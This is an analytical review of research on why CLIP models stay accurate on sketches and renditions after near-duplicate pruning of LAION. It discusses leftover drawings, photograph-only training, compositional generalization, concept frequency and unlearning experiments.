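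Much of this is due to size, since sketch-pruned is about 150 times larger than ImageNet-Train. ImageNet-Train has the larger share of close images, with about 10% passing 0.9 for ImageNet-Sketch, compared with less than 5% of sketch-pruned. But a model learns from all the images it trains on, and almost nine million images in sketch-pruned come within a tenth of some sketch's limit. That is slightly more than the 8.3 million images the rule deleted for ImageNet-Sketch. For ImageNet-R, the rule deleted 5.7 million images and left 7.4 million just below the limits.

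The researchers write that the images just under the similarity limit probably "greatly" dictate CLIP's performance, which is a little at odds with their conclusion that high similarity is not the main cause. If these images account for much of the performance, then similarity still matters and the limit was too high to show it. They didn't test this. One could lower every limit by a tenth and train again, which for ImageNet-Sketch would mean deleting at least 17 million images instead of 8.3 million.

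The counts are probably too low, because normalised similarity uses only the closest test image. For example, a LAION cartoon might have a similarity of 0.63 to a dog sketch with a limit of 0.71, and 0.54 to a corkscrew sketch with a limit of 0.55. The dog sketch is closer, so the cartoon's normalised similarity is 0.89 and it isn't counted, even though it is just under the limit for the corkscrew.

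Normalised similarity also doesn't separate drawings from photographs. Nearly all of ImageNet-Train's 131,087 images must be photographs, because the dataset has very few renditions. LAION's 8.9 million images could range from photographs of violins to ink drawings of cellos.

### Copies of test images and images of the same kind

In 2024 the same team, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, studied the role of image style. They distinguish sample contamination, where the training data contains copies or close relatives of particular test images, from domain contamination, where it contains other images of the same kind or style as the test set. A LAION copy of a test sketch of a violin is sample contamination, while a pencil drawing of a lighthouse that resembles no particular test image is domain contamination. The lighthouse drawing can't help the model recognise that violin, but it may help the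 model learn how pencil lines represent objects.

In 2024 the researchers described the 2023 deletions as a correction for sample contamination, and they expected the deleted images to be duplicates or near-duplicates of test images. The 2023 rule deleted far more than that. It removed 8.3 million images, but only 1,553 of the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch have a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, so nearly all of the deleted images must have resembled a sketch without copying it. The criticism is still right, because the rule can only delete drawings that resemble something in a test set, and a domain is much larger than any test set collected from it.

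### Sorting LAION by style

To count the remaining drawings, the team used its 2024 classifiers, which sort LAION's images into photographs, renditions and ambiguous images. One team member had labelled the 19,000 LAION images used to build them, at 750 to 1,000 an hour, starting from a rough classifier's predictions. Under the labelling rules, watermarked photographs still count as photographs, as do blurry old ones that still show texture. A stylised object on a plain background is a rendition, and a tattoo on a clearly visible hand or back is ambiguous. Two colleagues later relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority vote matched the original label on 93% of them.

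The team trained several classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images, used another 3,000 to set the thresholds and kept the last 3,000 for testing. They chose thresholds that gave each classifier 98% precision, meaning that 98% of the images it accepted as renditions were renditions. They then picked the classifier with the highest recall, the share of all renditions that it accepted.

They ended up with one classifier for photographs and one for renditions. The photograph classifier is a CLIP image encoder that they fine-tuned to sort images into the three categories. The rendition classifier uses a method from earlier work to estimate how likely an image is to come from one collection rather than another. On the last 3,000 images, precision stayed at 98% for renditions but fell to 95% for photographs.

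The strict thresholds that gave the classifiers high precision also lowered their recall, to 41% for photographs and 35% for renditions in the validation set. Images that the classifiers don't accept count as ambiguous, including many that a person would easily classify. The researchers therefore also report counts at the classifiers' default thresholds, where precision on renditions is 77%.

### How many renditions the rule left

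The table shows the share of each image type in three training sets. The last column uses the strict thresholds, and the others use the defaults.

| Training set | Photographs (%) | Ambiguous (%) | Renditions (%) | Renditions, strict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Train | 89.20 | 9.62 | 1.18 | 0.40 |
| LAION-200M | 60.74 | 25.41 | 13.86 | 7.90 |
| combined-pruned | 62.98 | 25.18 | 11.83 | 6.40 |

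Combined-pruned, the most heavily pruned set in the 2023 study, has almost the same make-up as LAION-200M. Its share of renditions is two percentage points lower by the default count and one and a half points lower by the strict count.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues' appendix gives exact counts for the three sets that the 2023 study pruned with renditions in mind. The percentages are calculated from those counts.

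| Pruned set | Renditions kept | Renditions deleted | Kept (%) | Kept, strict | Deleted, strict | Kept, strict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sketch-pruned | 24,016,047 | 3,654,180 | 86.8 | 13,266,999 | 2,482,751 | 84.2 |
| r-pruned | 24,304,991 | 3,365,236 | 87.8 | 13,338,759 | 2,410,991 | 84.7 |
| combined-pruned | 22,173,006 | 5,497,221 | 80.1 | 11,999,276 | 3,750,474 | 76.2 |

In every row, the kept and deleted renditions add up to 27,670,227 at the default thresholds and 15,749,750 at the strict ones, which matches the shares for LAION-200M. The paper's main text gives the strict count for combined-pruned as "around 11 million", but the count is almost exactly 12 million.

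At least three quarters of LAION's renditions survived the heaviest pruning, and about 85% survived pruning for ImageNet-Sketch alone. ImageNet-Train has about 15,000 renditions by the default count, while combined-pruned has 22 million, roughly 1,500 times as many. A CLIP model trained on combined-pruned therefore learns from far more drawings than an ImageNet model, even though the two training sets are about equally far from the test sketches by nearest-neighbour similarity.

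Even 22 million is probably too low. The strict classifier labels 7.90% of LAION-200M as renditions, and if it finds 35% to 41% of them, the true share is about 19% to 22%. Of the 13,000 hand-labelled images used for training, 2,978 (23%) were renditions. (The other 6,000 labelled images contain 1,000 of each type in each half, so they can't be used to estimate shares.) The default classifiers also labelled only 64% of ImageNet-R as renditions, whereas a person who labelled 1,000 of its images put the share at 86%. If the default classifiers' recall is about the same on the pruned data, combined-pruned contains around 30 million renditions.

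By the default count, 44% of the images the pruning rule removed for ImageNet-Sketch were renditions, as were 59% of those it removed for ImageNet-R. Renditions make up only 14% of LAION-200M, so the rule removed them at a higher rate than other images. But it also removed many photographs and mixed images, which is consistent with a similarity score that depends on content as well as style. For example, a LAION photograph of a violin can be more similar to a violin sketch than any ImageNet photograph is.

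At least 1.5 million of the deleted renditions were highly similar to both ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. At most 2.8 million images of any type were deleted for both test sets, so most of these were renditions. This helps explain why pruning for either test set lowered accuracy on the other.

Nobody has published a count of what the remaining drawings show. They could be mostly logos, cartoon characters and greeting cards, or include many drawings of ImageNet objects in styles that the test sets lack.

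### Training on photographs alone

A large number of leftover drawings matters only if CLIP learns from them. To find out, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the strict classifiers to extract 56.7 million photographs from LAION-200M, a set they call LAION-Natural, and 15.7 million renditions, which they call LAION-Rendition. They then trained ViT-B/32 models from scratch, with 32 epochs as in 2023, on four datasets of about 57 million images:

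- LAION-Natural, which contains only photographs.
- LAION-Mix-13M, which is LAION-Natural with 13 million photographs swapped for renditions.
- LAION-Mix-16M, where they swapped 16 million.
- LAION-Rand-57M, a random sample of LAION-200M.

The researchers tested the models on the six ImageNet sets and on DomainNet, which covers about 345 classes in six styles, including clip art, paintings and quick doodles. The table gives average percent accuracy over five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions. The cleaned versions contain only the test images that the strict classifiers placed in the right category.

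| Training set | Renditions | Renditions, cleaned | Photographs | Photographs, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 21.98 | 17.81 | 36.88 | 39.72 |
| LAION-Mix-13M | 40.48 | 40.78 | 37.28 | 38.97 |
| LAION-Mix-16M | 41.46 | 42.07 | 36.92 | 38.58 |
| LAION-Rand-57M | 40.66 | 39.58 | 37.62 | 36.99 |

CLIP's accuracy on renditions falls from 40.66% to 21.98% when its training data contains no renditions. Swapping in 13 million renditions brings it back to 40.48%. Accuracy on photographs stays within one percentage point of 37% throughout, so the photographs-only model is worse specifically on renditions.

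The drop is larger on the cleaned test sets, where the photographs-only model scores less than half as high as the random-sample model. Its scores on the ordinary sets are inflated because some of their images are not renditions. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images that the team labelled by hand, 22 were photographs and 119 were ambiguous.

The researchers divided the accuracy of the photographs-only model by that of the random-sample model at each of the five dataset sizes. The ratio was about 0.4 on most of the cleaned rendition sets and hardly changed with dataset size. On the photographs, it was around 1 or a little higher.

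They also trained ResNet-50 models on about a million ImageNet images that the classifier accepted as photographs, and on random ImageNet subsets of similar size. They found no significant difference on any test set. Removing ImageNet's few renditions barely affects an ImageNet model's performance, so the model's low accuracy on sketches is a fair example of what a conventional classifier can learn from photographs alone.

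### Limits of the photographs-only test

The strict thresholds class 64% of LAION-200M as ambiguous, and LAION-Natural and the mixes exclude all of these images. The random sample includes them, so part of its lead over LAION-Natural could come from images such as a photograph of a mug with a cartoon on it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't study ambiguous images separately, but they expect those with elements of both styles to help a lot. Comparing LAION-Natural with LAION-Mix-13M is cleaner because neither contains ambiguous images, and there the renditions alone make a difference of 18.5 points.

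The researchers also did not control which objects appear in each set. Some objects may occur on the web mainly as clip art, so the captions in a training set of only photographs would rarely name them. The steady accuracy on photographs suggests that this isn't the main cause, at least for common objects.

Some drawings probably got into LAION-Natural too. The researchers describe their sets as strictly out of domain, but even a 1% error rate would leave more than half a million images that aren't photographs. If some of those are drawings, a model trained only on photographs would score below 21.98%.

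Scale and architecture are less worrying, though the evidence is indirect. The largest model in the comparison trained on 57 million images, and nobody has run the test with 200 or 400 million photographs. The accuracy ratio was stable over a fourteenfold range of training set sizes, which is some reason to expect it to hold for larger ones. All the CLIP models are ViT-B/32. For other architectures and losses, the researchers rely on Fang and colleagues, who found that neither changed robustness much.

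### Two papers by one team

The 2023 paper's five authors are all among the seven who wrote the 2024 paper, where Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that their result "directly challenges" the earlier one. The experiments do not contradict each other. In 2023, the team removed the images closest to the test sets but kept most of the renditions, and accuracy on sketches fell by about an eighth. Accuracy on renditions fell by almost half when the team removed nearly all the renditions in 2024.

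The LAION-Mix results may explain why the 2023 loss was small. Going from no renditions to 13 million raised accuracy by 18.5 points, and going from 13 to 16 million raised it by only one more point. The researchers also varied the size of the training set and found that a model trained on more photographs needs far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Combined-pruned has well over a hundred million photographs and at least 12 million renditions, so a model trained on it should do well on sketches even if CLIP's accuracy on them comes mostly from having seen other drawings.

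The highly similar images still seem to have contributed more to performance than ordinary renditions. In the mixes, cutting renditions by about a fifth, from 16 million to 13 million, lowered the average score by one point. Combined-pruning removed about a fifth to a quarter of the renditions and lowered scores by 6.1 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 5.0 on ImageNet-R. The comparison is rough because the mixes are much smaller, their scores average seven test sets, and combined-pruning also deleted millions of photographs and ambiguous images. But a difference this large would be hard to explain if closeness to the test images had no effect.

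The 2024 results do challenge the interpretation in the 2023 paper. Its conclusion about more generalizable features could easily be read to mean that CLIP copes with sketches without having learned from any, and the 2024 experiment is strong evidence against that reading. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did state in the 2023 paper that they were not testing true out-of-domain performance, and they noted that sketches of other animals and objects remained in the data.

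The 2024 paper sometimes overstates in the other direction. In the main text, Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that the remaining renditions "might have played a significant role" in the pruned models' accuracy. In the appendix, they use the same renditions to explain an "insignificant drop in performance", although the drop of five or six points on sketches is several times larger than the variation between near-identical runs. They write in the abstract that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalization, but a model trained only on photographs still classifies 22% of renditions correctly, and they also write that CLIP generalizes slightly. On their project page, they say only that such images in the training set "significantly" influence CLIP's performance on these shifts, which is closer to what they measured.

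Neither paper tests how much the leftover drawings contributed to the accuracy on sketches that CLIP kept after the 2023 pruning. To test this, the team could delete the 22 million renditions that the default classifiers find in combined-pruned and train CLIP on the rest, then train a second model on combined-pruned with 22 million random images removed as a control. If the first model's accuracy on sketches fell towards that of the photographs-only models, the leftover drawings would account for most of the accuracy that remained in 2023. The team had both the pruned sets and the classifiers in 2024, but used them only to count the renditions.

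## Other explanations for the accuracy that remained

The renditions left in the pruned data probably account for much of CLIP's remaining accuracy. But drawings of other things can't teach a model what a violin looks like, so if the model recognises a violin sketch without having trained on a close match, it must have learned about violins elsewhere, perhaps from photographs.

Later studies have tested whether CLIP can combine an object and a style that it learned separately, whether its accuracy depends on how often the object appears in the training data, and whether similar training images help only if the model learned them well.

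### Dog sketches from cat sketches and dog photographs

In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues left open whether CLIP can learn from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs to recognise sketches of dogs. This would be compositional generalization, the ability to handle combinations of things that appeared only separately in the training data.

Dog sketches that looked less like the test images could stay, although the example makes it sound as if pruning removed the dog sketches and left the cat sketches. The pruned models may therefore have learned to recognize dog sketches from those that remained, without combining anything.

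Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) ruled this out in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by building small training sets whose contents they controlled. They used DomainNet and held out the sketches of 15 classes, including lion, banana and saxophone. They then trained ResNet-50 CLIP models and tested them on sketches of those 15 classes, with all 345 class names as possible answers.

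Every training set included photographs of all the classes. These came from DomainNet and from the captioned Flickr photographs that Fang and colleagues had assembled from ImageNet. The table shows what else each training set contained and the resulting accuracy. The "other styles" are clip art, infographics, paintings and quick doodles, and they include images of the 15 held-out classes.

| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on held-out sketches (%) |
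|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Sketches of the other 330 DomainNet classes | 19.2 |
| Sketches of ImageNet classes that DomainNet lacks | 27.1 |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Other styles and sketches of the other 330 classes | 28.1 |
| Other styles and sketches of ImageNet classes that DomainNet lacks | 36.9 |
| Other styles and sketches of all 345 classes | 44.3 |

The second row shows the cat-and-dog experiment, where the sketches of other classes didn't help at all. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut of labeling every sketch as one of the 330 classes it had seen as sketches, so it would mislabel a sketch of a lion. To check, they replaced the sketches of those classes with sketches of things that were not possible answers, and accuracy rose to 27.1%. In further runs that mixed both kinds of sketch, accuracy mostly rose as they removed classes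 that were possible answers.

The model trained on the other styles reached 30.1% accuracy without training on any sketches. Clip art and paintings helped most, while infographics and doodles helped little or slightly lowered accuracy. This matters for the pruning study because removing images similar to ImageNet-Sketch from LAION can leave plenty of clip art behind.

The best model trained without sketches of the held-out classes reached 36.9%, about 70% of the way from the accuracy of the photographs-only model to that of the model trained on sketches of every class. Kempf and colleagues compare LAION-200M to the last row of the table and the pruned sets to the row above it. They suggest that recombination could be the main reason CLIP kept its accuracy in the 2023 study, but add that further analysis would have to rule out other factors.

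The 36.9% model had no training sketches of any class among the possible answers, while pruned LAION can contain sketches of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. This difference weakens the comparison. The sketches in LAION could hurt the pruned models through the shortcut, but they also let the models learn the right answers directly. The 2023 result is therefore consistent with recombination but isn't evidence for it.

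CLIP also lost less accuracy than Kempf and colleagues' models. Without the held-out sketches, those models lost 17% of their accuracy in the best case and 37% when the other sketches showed possible answers. CLIP lost about 11% after sketch-pruning. Much larger training sets might make recombination easier, but the sketches that remained in LAION would also explain the smaller loss.

Recombination failed almost completely on DomainNet's doodles. A model trained on doodles of 330 classes correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from those classes and 1.7% from the held-out classes. Removing mentions of the style from the captions didn't help. Kempf and colleagues found that the model processed doodles with fewer of the internal features it used for other styles, and they argue that a model can only recognize an object learned from photographs in a new style if the two styles share such features.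 If so, recombination would help more with detailed sketches than with crude ones.

These models are much smaller than the ones in the pruning study. When Kempf and colleagues replaced the Flickr photographs with CC12M, a set of millions of captioned web images, adding every other style except sketches raised accuracy on the held-out sketches from 48.3% to 51.2%. They think the gain was small because CC12M already contains many sketches and clip-art images. A small vision transformer, closer in type to the pruning study's models, scored between 5.8% and 8.3% in every setting, which is too low to conclude much about recombination.

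### How often a concept appears in training

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* counted how often 4,029 concepts, mainly class names and nouns from captions, appear in several training sets. An image-caption pair counted only if the caption contained the word and an image-tagging network found the object in the picture. The paper then compared these counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models on each concept.

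The relationship was roughly

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(count)

so each tenfold increase in the number of images raises accuracy by about the same number of points. The researchers call this an exponential need for data. For a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, average accuracy was 46.4% on concepts with 1 to 10 images, 50.5% with 10 to 100, 56.0% with 100 to 1,000 and 65.0% with 1,000 to 10,000. That is about 6 points per tenfold increase on average, and 9 points for the last step.

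The counts are noisy. The same model scored 47.4% on concepts with a count of zero, slightly more than on concepts with 1 to 10 images. The researchers acknowledge that their method misses some images, so many of the zero-count concepts probably did occur in the training data.

Common concepts also tend to have closer matches in the training data, so the researchers repeated the analysis after near-pruning 50 million images from LAION-200M. They trained CLIP on the remaining images and counted the concepts again. Accuracy was substantially lower, but it still increased with the logarithm of a concept's count.

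The control is useful but partial. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers deleted the images closest to ImageNet-Val but measured accuracy on 17 classification datasets, including satellite images, textures and aircraft models. Many images close to the other test sets would have stayed in the training data. None of the 17 datasets is ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R, so the study doesn't measure how frequency affects accuracy on drawings.

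The trend also comes from comparing different concepts, not the same concept at different frequencies. The rarest concepts in LAION-400M include many bird species, dog breeds and aircraft variants, such as the Black Rosy Finch and the Airbus A310, that are hard to tell from similar ones however often they appear. Difficulty may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of frequency.

If class frequency alone determined accuracy and style didn't matter, sketch-pruning should have lowered accuracy on photographs about as much as on sketches, but accuracy on photographs barely changed. Given the slopes above, frequency alone could explain the 5.4-point loss on sketches only if a typical ImageNet class had lost between three quarters and seven-eighths of its images. Sketch-pruning deleted only 4% of LAION-200M, though some classes might have lost that large a share because the deleted images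 were not a random sample.

The number of images of an object therefore can't explain the loss on sketches. It could help explain why most of the accuracy remained, since the deletion left most pictures of most objects in place. But it isn't enough on its own, because CLIP models trained only on photographs lose about half their accuracy on renditions while remaining as accurate on photographs. Accuracy might depend on how often the object and the style each appear.

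### Combining frequency and recombination

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues tested this for pairs and groups of objects in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025). Wiedemer, Bethge and Brendel also worked on the 2023 pruning study. The team searched two collections of captioned photographs for test images with a combination of objects that never occurred together in a model's training data, although each object occurred on its own. A model then had to find the right image for a caption, or the right caption for an image.

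They predicted success from the geometric mean of the objects' counts. For two objects, it is

f_avg = √(f₁ · f₂)

If one object appears in a million training pairs and the other in 100, f_avg is 10,000, the same as for two objects that each appear 10,000 times. So a rare object lowers the prediction a lot, however common its partner is. Wiedemer and colleagues chose this measure because they assumed a model has to recognise each object independently.

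Models trained on real images and models trained on synthetic images were both more likely to find the right match when f_avg was higher, for new combinations as well as familiar ones. When searching for images by caption, the models did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones, but they did slightly worse on new combinations when searching for captions by image.

The models may have trained on many of the combinations counted as new, because an object counts as present only if it appears in both the caption and the picture. A photograph of a dog on a sofa captioned "my dog", for example, doesn't count as a picture of a dog and a sofa. In the caption searches, 89% to 98% of the test images counted as new combinations. The researchers attribute this to background objects that captions often leave out.

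The study covers only objects, because the tagging method can't reliably count styles. Wiedemer and colleagues expect the result to hold for other pairings, such as texture and shape. If it also held for style, accuracy on violin sketches would depend on the geometric mean of the number of violin pictures and the number of sketches.

This allows a rough check of the idea against the pruning study. Sketch-pruning deleted about 13% of LAION-200M's renditions. If the number of violin pictures stayed about the same, f_avg would fall by about 7%. Given the slopes from the concept study, accuracy should then fall by less than half a point, but it fell by more than five. The estimate is crude because Wiedemer and colleagues measured retrieval, not classification, but the actual loss was at least ten times larger. Plentiful drawings and photographs can explain why accuracy didn't fall further, but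 not why it fell as much as it did.

### How well CLIP learned the similar images

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* that accuracy depends on how well the model learned similar images in its training data, not only on whether they were there.

They studied fine-tuned CLIP models, not zero-shot ones. In a typical test, they took a ViT-B/16 CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, fine-tuned it on labelled images in several styles, and tested it on a style they had left out. They used five collections of datasets, including DomainNet and PACS. PACS has seven classes, each with photographs, art, cartoons and sketches.

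For each test image, they computed two scores. One was its perceptual similarity to the closest image in LAION-400M, as in the pruning study. The other, which they call the alignment score, was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the image and of a sentence with its correct label, such as "A photo of a violin". They computed the alignment score with the original CLIP model, before any fine-tuning.

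Accuracy rose only slightly with perceptual similarity, but it rose from near zero to almost perfect as the alignment score increased. Teterwak and colleagues split the test images into well-aligned and poorly aligned groups at a score of 0.21. They left out images below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and images above 0.4, many of which contained the label as written text.

Every fine-tuning method tested had an average accuracy 24 to 29 points higher on the well-aligned group than on the other group. The best single method reached 84.7% on the well-aligned group and 57.1% on the other. Dividing the images by perceptual similarity instead gave an average gap of about 6 points, and on one of the five collections the less similar images were easier.

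This doesn't show that alignment explains CLIP's accuracy. A model that places a sketch near the word "violin" will usually classify it as a violin, but the question is why it places the sketch there. Teterwak and colleagues say they make no assumptions about how the alignment arose.

Another problem is that Teterwak and colleagues found a similar gap in DINOv2, which learned from images without captions and so can't have learned the same links between pictures and words. On OfficeHome, a collection of images of household and office objects, the fine-tuned DINOv2 scored 58.9% on the images that CLIP had aligned poorly and 87.4% on those it had aligned well. CLIP scored 60.0% and 90.7%. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that the two networks had similar training data. A simpler explanation is that many of the poorly aligned images are hard for any model, for example because the object is small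 or the scene is cluttered. They found that images with smaller objects tended to have lower alignment scores.

The groups may also differ in size. On PACS, only 11% of the kept images were poorly aligned. Comparing the hardest tenth of a test set with the rest usually shows a large gap, and the gap from the similarity split also depends on its cutoff.

The fine-tuning images provide better evidence for their argument. On OfficeHome, accuracy rose strongly with a test image's similarity to the closest fine-tuning image. The fine-tuning images had correct labels, while the LAION images came with whatever text was on the web page. This fits the idea that a similar image helps mainly when its text names the object, but the model was also trained on the fine-tuning images more recently, which may give them more influence.

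The 2023 study found a much stronger link between similarity and accuracy, but its models were not fine-tuned. Fine-tuning trains a model directly on labelled images of each class, so it may raise accuracy most on images that had no close match in LAION, which would weaken that link.

The pruning experiment doesn't help decide whether the quality of learning matters, because the pruning rule ignores captions. If only the well-captioned images mattered, the five-point loss came from an unknown fraction of the 8.3 million images deleted for ImageNet-Sketch.

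### Where the explanations disagree

All these explanations are consistent with CLIP keeping most of its accuracy after pruning, so the 2023 result can't distinguish between them. They would predict different results for experiments that deleted images by content, style or caption.

One could delete every drawing of a dog from LAION, keep the dog photographs and all other drawings, train a new CLIP model on what remains, and test it on dog sketches. If CLIP recombines objects and styles well, the new model should keep most of its accuracy on dog sketches. If CLIP relies on well-captioned drawings of dogs, accuracy should fall sharply. If only the number of dog pictures matters, accuracy should barely change, because dog photographs probably far outnumber dog drawings.

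Deleting nine-tenths of the dog photographs instead, while keeping all the drawings, would test the role of frequency. If the trend across concepts holds, accuracy would fall by six to nine points on both photographs and sketches of dogs. If the model relies on recombination, accuracy on sketches should also fall, because the model would have fewer photographs from which to learn the shape of a dog. If it learns mostly from similar drawings, accuracy on sketches should fall little.

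One could test the effect of captions by keeping all the drawings and replacing the captions of the dog drawings with file names. If similar images help only when their captions name the object, this should lower accuracy about as much as deleting the dog drawings. A model that recognizes dog drawings by combining what it learned from dog photographs and other drawings should barely be affected.

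The results of Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model in the first experiment may label dog sketches as cats, wolves or foxes, which are all possible answers, if the remaining drawings show those animals. A fair test would therefore need to record the model's wrong answers as well as its accuracy.

### Unlearning instead of retraining

Each of these experiments requires training at least one new CLIP model from scratch. *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses an approach that takes less compute, which is to make a trained ViT-B/32 CLIP model forget DomainNet through unlearning.

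They attached a small classifier to the image encoder and trained it to distinguish DomainNet images from random noise, while training the encoder to make the two indistinguishable. They also continued the model's ordinary training on 595,000 captioned images so that it would keep its other knowledge. They wanted to compare fine-tuning methods on a model with less prior knowledge of the test domains, not to explain CLIP's robustness.

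The table shows zero-shot accuracy, in percent, before any changes, after the ordinary extra training alone, and after extra training with unlearning.

| Test set | Original | Extra training only | With unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Val | 54.2 | 52.0 | 48.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 59.7 | 56.8 | 52.7 |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5 | 80.7 | 73.3 |
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9 | 57.2 | 45.5 |
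| DomainNet doodles | 12.1 | 8.2 | 0.3 |

Compared with extra training alone, unlearning lowered accuracy by 11.7 points on DomainNet's sketches but by only 0.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, by 3.2 points on ImageNet-Val and 7.4 on DomainNet's photographs. The method seems to have made the model worse at DomainNet images in particular, and somewhat worse in general, without removing its knowledge of sketches.

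To answer this question, unlearning would have to remove one style or one combination, such as dog sketches, and leave the rest intact. Even then, features the encoder learned from dog sketches may still help it with other sketches, which can't happen in a model trained from scratch without dog sketches.

The measurements are also too imprecise to confirm the small change on ImageNet-Sketch. Another table in the paper lists 27.4% on that dataset for what appears to be the same unlearned model, 3.3 points below the figure above, although both tables give the same average over 33 datasets.
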